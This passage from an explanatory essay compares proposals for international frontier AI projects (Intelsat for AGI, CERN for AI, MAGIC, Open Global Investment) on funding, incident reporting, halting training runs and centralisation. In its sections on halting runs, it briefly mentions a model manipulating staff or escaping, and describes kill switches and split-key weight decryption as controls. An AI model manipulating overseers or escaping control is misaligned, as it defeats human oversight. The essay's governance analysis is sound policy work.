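The automatic share of profits looks too small to persuade China to join. Of the 10 percent set aside for cooperating countries, half would be divided equally and half in proportion to population. If every country cooperated, China, with about 17 percent of the world's people, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the project. It could buy more, but it would be giving up its own frontier AI for a minority stake in a project that the United States largely controlled. Its main reason to join would have to be the threat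 of losing trade or a shared fear of catastrophe.

The plan would also speed up AI development at first. Forethought wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down later. This makes sense only if the project does slow down. Labs have used the same argument to justify racing, and a project that had spent a trillion dollars getting ahead would face strong pressure to use its lead.

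A CERN for AI would probably add another competitor to the race to build frontier AI, which makes the race more dangerous in most of the economic models described earlier. Its designers want it to make Europe more competitive from the start, and to become an institution that could one day advance the capabilities of the world's most powerful systems. Pataki and Reddel argue in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that catching up will cost more the longer Europe waits.

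Europe might not get close enough to the frontier to affect the race much. The online edition of *Building CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' blueprint, budgets about €25 billion for data centres over three years, or some €8 billion a year, and notes that Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. With the proposed budget, the institution might do more for safety by concentrating on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and sharing its results with everyone. It would then be a research joint venture like Sematech, but for safety work with high spillovers.

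Bostrom acknowledges that in the version of his proposal with several companies, they would still race each other. In the one-company version, the government could license a single developer or help it buy its competitors. Foreign rivals might then race a little less hard, because they would own part of the leader and profit from its success. Bostrom doesn't expect this to make them give up their own projects under present conditions.

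He also points out that founding a CERN or an Intelsat for AI would not remove any competitors. Either project would need a separate agreement banning everyone else from building frontier AI. Governments willing to sign such a ban might be just as willing to let a single company do the work. The ban therefore does much more to end racing than the choice of who builds the AI, although some governments might accept a ban that favoured a joint project but never one that favoured an American company.

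### Who would pay for safety work

When a joint project funds all its work from one budget, no member can save money by leaving the safety work to others. This solves the free-riding problem in the first section's example of five firms, but members can still vote to spend too little. Sharing costs gives the largest member a reason to fund more safety work. In Forethought's plan, an extra dollar of safety work would cost the United States 52 cents, compared with the full dollar in a purely American project.

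The member with the most votes might be the least willing to pause, even though it could best afford the safety research. The United States would bear about half of the profits lost in a pause, but only about 4 percent of the people at risk from a worldwide catastrophe live there. A founder with 2 percent of the shares would lose far less.

A project that hired companies to do the work would struggle as much as Airbus did to find out what the work really cost. If it hired several, they might race one another for the next contract. Paying them to find faults, as well as to produce stronger models, would help.

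MAGIC's member states would pay for a project whose stated purpose is safety, so its managers would have less reason to treat safety as an extra expense. Members would still expect benefits in return. Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with narrow scientific tools, such as systems for medical research. These could satisfy members for a while without requiring more powerful general AI.

Under Open Global Investment, shareholders pay and the host government decides how much safety work is compulsory, which is close to the present arrangement. Bostrom sees the private funding as an advantage, since many governments could not afford a share in a leading project. But the promise not to seize the company could make a regulator more hesitant to intervene. A two-year halt might cost investors nearly as much as a seizure, and they would surely argue that it broke the promise. Any treaty or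 law protecting investors would need a clear exception for safety.

### Who would see incidents

Intelsat gave its members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AI project could not be as open, because information that helped members judge a model's safety might also help a thief copy it or a member build its own. Under the MAGIC proposal, scientists would do compartmentalized work and could be imprisoned for leaks, and managers would vet research before sharing it even with member states. A member government could therefore vote on a training run without being told about failures in the previous one.

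The European blueprint does better on this point. The institution's managers would report to the member states every quarter, and two boards of independent experts would carry out audits and publish parts of them. However, quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency, and only six would fit into the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes quicker reporting channels. The paper concerns a project under the American government and takes no position on whether there should be one, but a consortium could adopt most of its ideas. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, each time they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous ability from a list. They would have to report an ability well before it became serious enough to require a pause.

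For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse points to a system that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could also have someone else present their case to a panel, so that they could remain anonymous.

A consortium would have to decide whether to send such a warning to every member at once. If it went first to the project's director, a government might learn of a serious failure only after others had decided how to present it. ITER's council and staff knew about the faulty vessel parts long before the public did. The consortium could send all members a short alert immediately, and keeping the technical details within a small cleared group would protect most of the secrets.

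### Who could stop a run

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as Toyota lets its assembly workers stop the production line. The employee would contact a designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Within about an hour, the employee would have to justify the halt to the project's auditors and risk monitors. If the threat seemed credible, the case would go to the board within several more hours.

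Letting staff order a halt themselves is much faster than a vote among governments. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly, since longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a more cautious version in which staff could only request a halt, though that might be too slow if a model were about to escape.

The board would also have to approve each new stage by a supermajority. These would include the start of pretraining, the training that follows it, use of the model inside the project and any extension of its access to other systems. At each stage, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. If they couldn't make one, the project would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to make a watertight case for very advanced models before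 it becomes possible to train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

This board would consist of experts in AI risk, appointed much as the United States appoints its nuclear regulators, and its decisions would be binding. Under the European blueprint, experts would only advise on scaling up, and government representatives would decide. ITER's experience supports binding powers, because the French regulator, not the project's members, refused to let the project weld faulty parts together. An expert board inside the project would still be less independent than that regulator, especially if the member states could replace it after an unwelcome decision.

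Members could also build the power to halt into the hardware. Bostrom describes a system in which several countries each hold a key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centres down by staying silent. Raising the minimum to eight would let any two do it.

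Bostrom and Forethought both propose kill switches mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but the same switches could stop a dangerous run. Forethought would also split the encrypted model weights among the nine founders and require two-thirds of them to agree to decrypt the weights, so four founders could block decryption. These measures would work even if the largest member ignored a vote, provided engineers could make them secure. They would not stop a copy of the model that had already left the data centres.

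### The case against centralising

The main arguments for a single project are that it could pause without losing its lead and could apply one set of safety limits to all frontier work. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that competing companies' safety policies tend to be vague, and that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival got ahead. A project with no rivals wouldn't have that reason to lower its safeguards, but it would give very few people control of the most powerful AI.

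Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country acting alone, because each member would insist on checks against the others. This is plausible, but a member with 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centres on its soil would be hard to restrain if it stopped accepting those checks. Bostrom prefers to divide power between a company and a government, either of which could refuse to go along with the other. His one-company version depends on the two staying independent of each other, but a government that had eliminated the company's competitors and staked national security on the company's success would not be a neutral regulator.

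Security is harder to judge. A joint project would have fewer buildings to guard than several labs, and it would have help from intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that without such help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing their models. But a joint project would also employ people from many countries, and a single successful spy could steal all of its work.

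The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, is a poor example for Hausenloy and colleagues to cite as proof that large projects can keep secrets. Britain's contribution helped the project, but the most damaging leak came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived at Los Alamos with the British team and passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

A single project might also lose useful ideas. Suppose each method of making AI safe has a 20 percent chance of working, and the methods succeed or fail independently. Five labs that each tried a different method would have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that worked. A central project that tried only two would have a 36 percent chance. But if all five labs used the same method, their chance would be only 20 percent, so having more labs helps only if they try different methods.

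Hausenloy and colleagues accept that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could become a network of fewer than ten labs, each choosing its own scientific direction, although this would make security harder. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, which preceded the European blueprint, also calls for pursuing several lines of research at once. A central project can fund variety if its managers want to, but it cannot easily reproduce a rival's incentive to find its mistakes, which OpenAI and Anthropic had when they tested each other's models in 2025.

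### The time it would take

Bostrom's most practical objection is that international projects take too long to set up. Intelsat took two years to get from an act of Congress to an interim agreement, even though the United States was eager and its allies were in a weak position. An AI project that took as long would come too late in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Open Global Investment could start at once, since companies, shareholders and regulators already exist.

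The European blueprint proposes saving time by using an existing type of EU body called a joint undertaking. EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for Europe, took this form and began work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EU auditors found that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, bringing its staff to 36. Its restrictions on pay and nationality made hiring harder. A frontier AI project would need hundreds of researchers whom private labs also want.

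The EU has so far taken a smaller step, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Centre for Future Generations told the Commission that a well-designed RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion article in Science|Business, dismisses the Commission's initiatives as far short of what Europe needs. Governments elsewhere are also more interested in supervising AI than in building it together. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body.

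Forethought accepts that governments are unlikely to found an Intelsat for AGI at present. It argues for working out the details now, in case an accident or a sudden advance changes their minds. A treaty drafted in advance could save months of negotiation, but the project would still have to hire staff, secure buildings and gather chips after governments signed.
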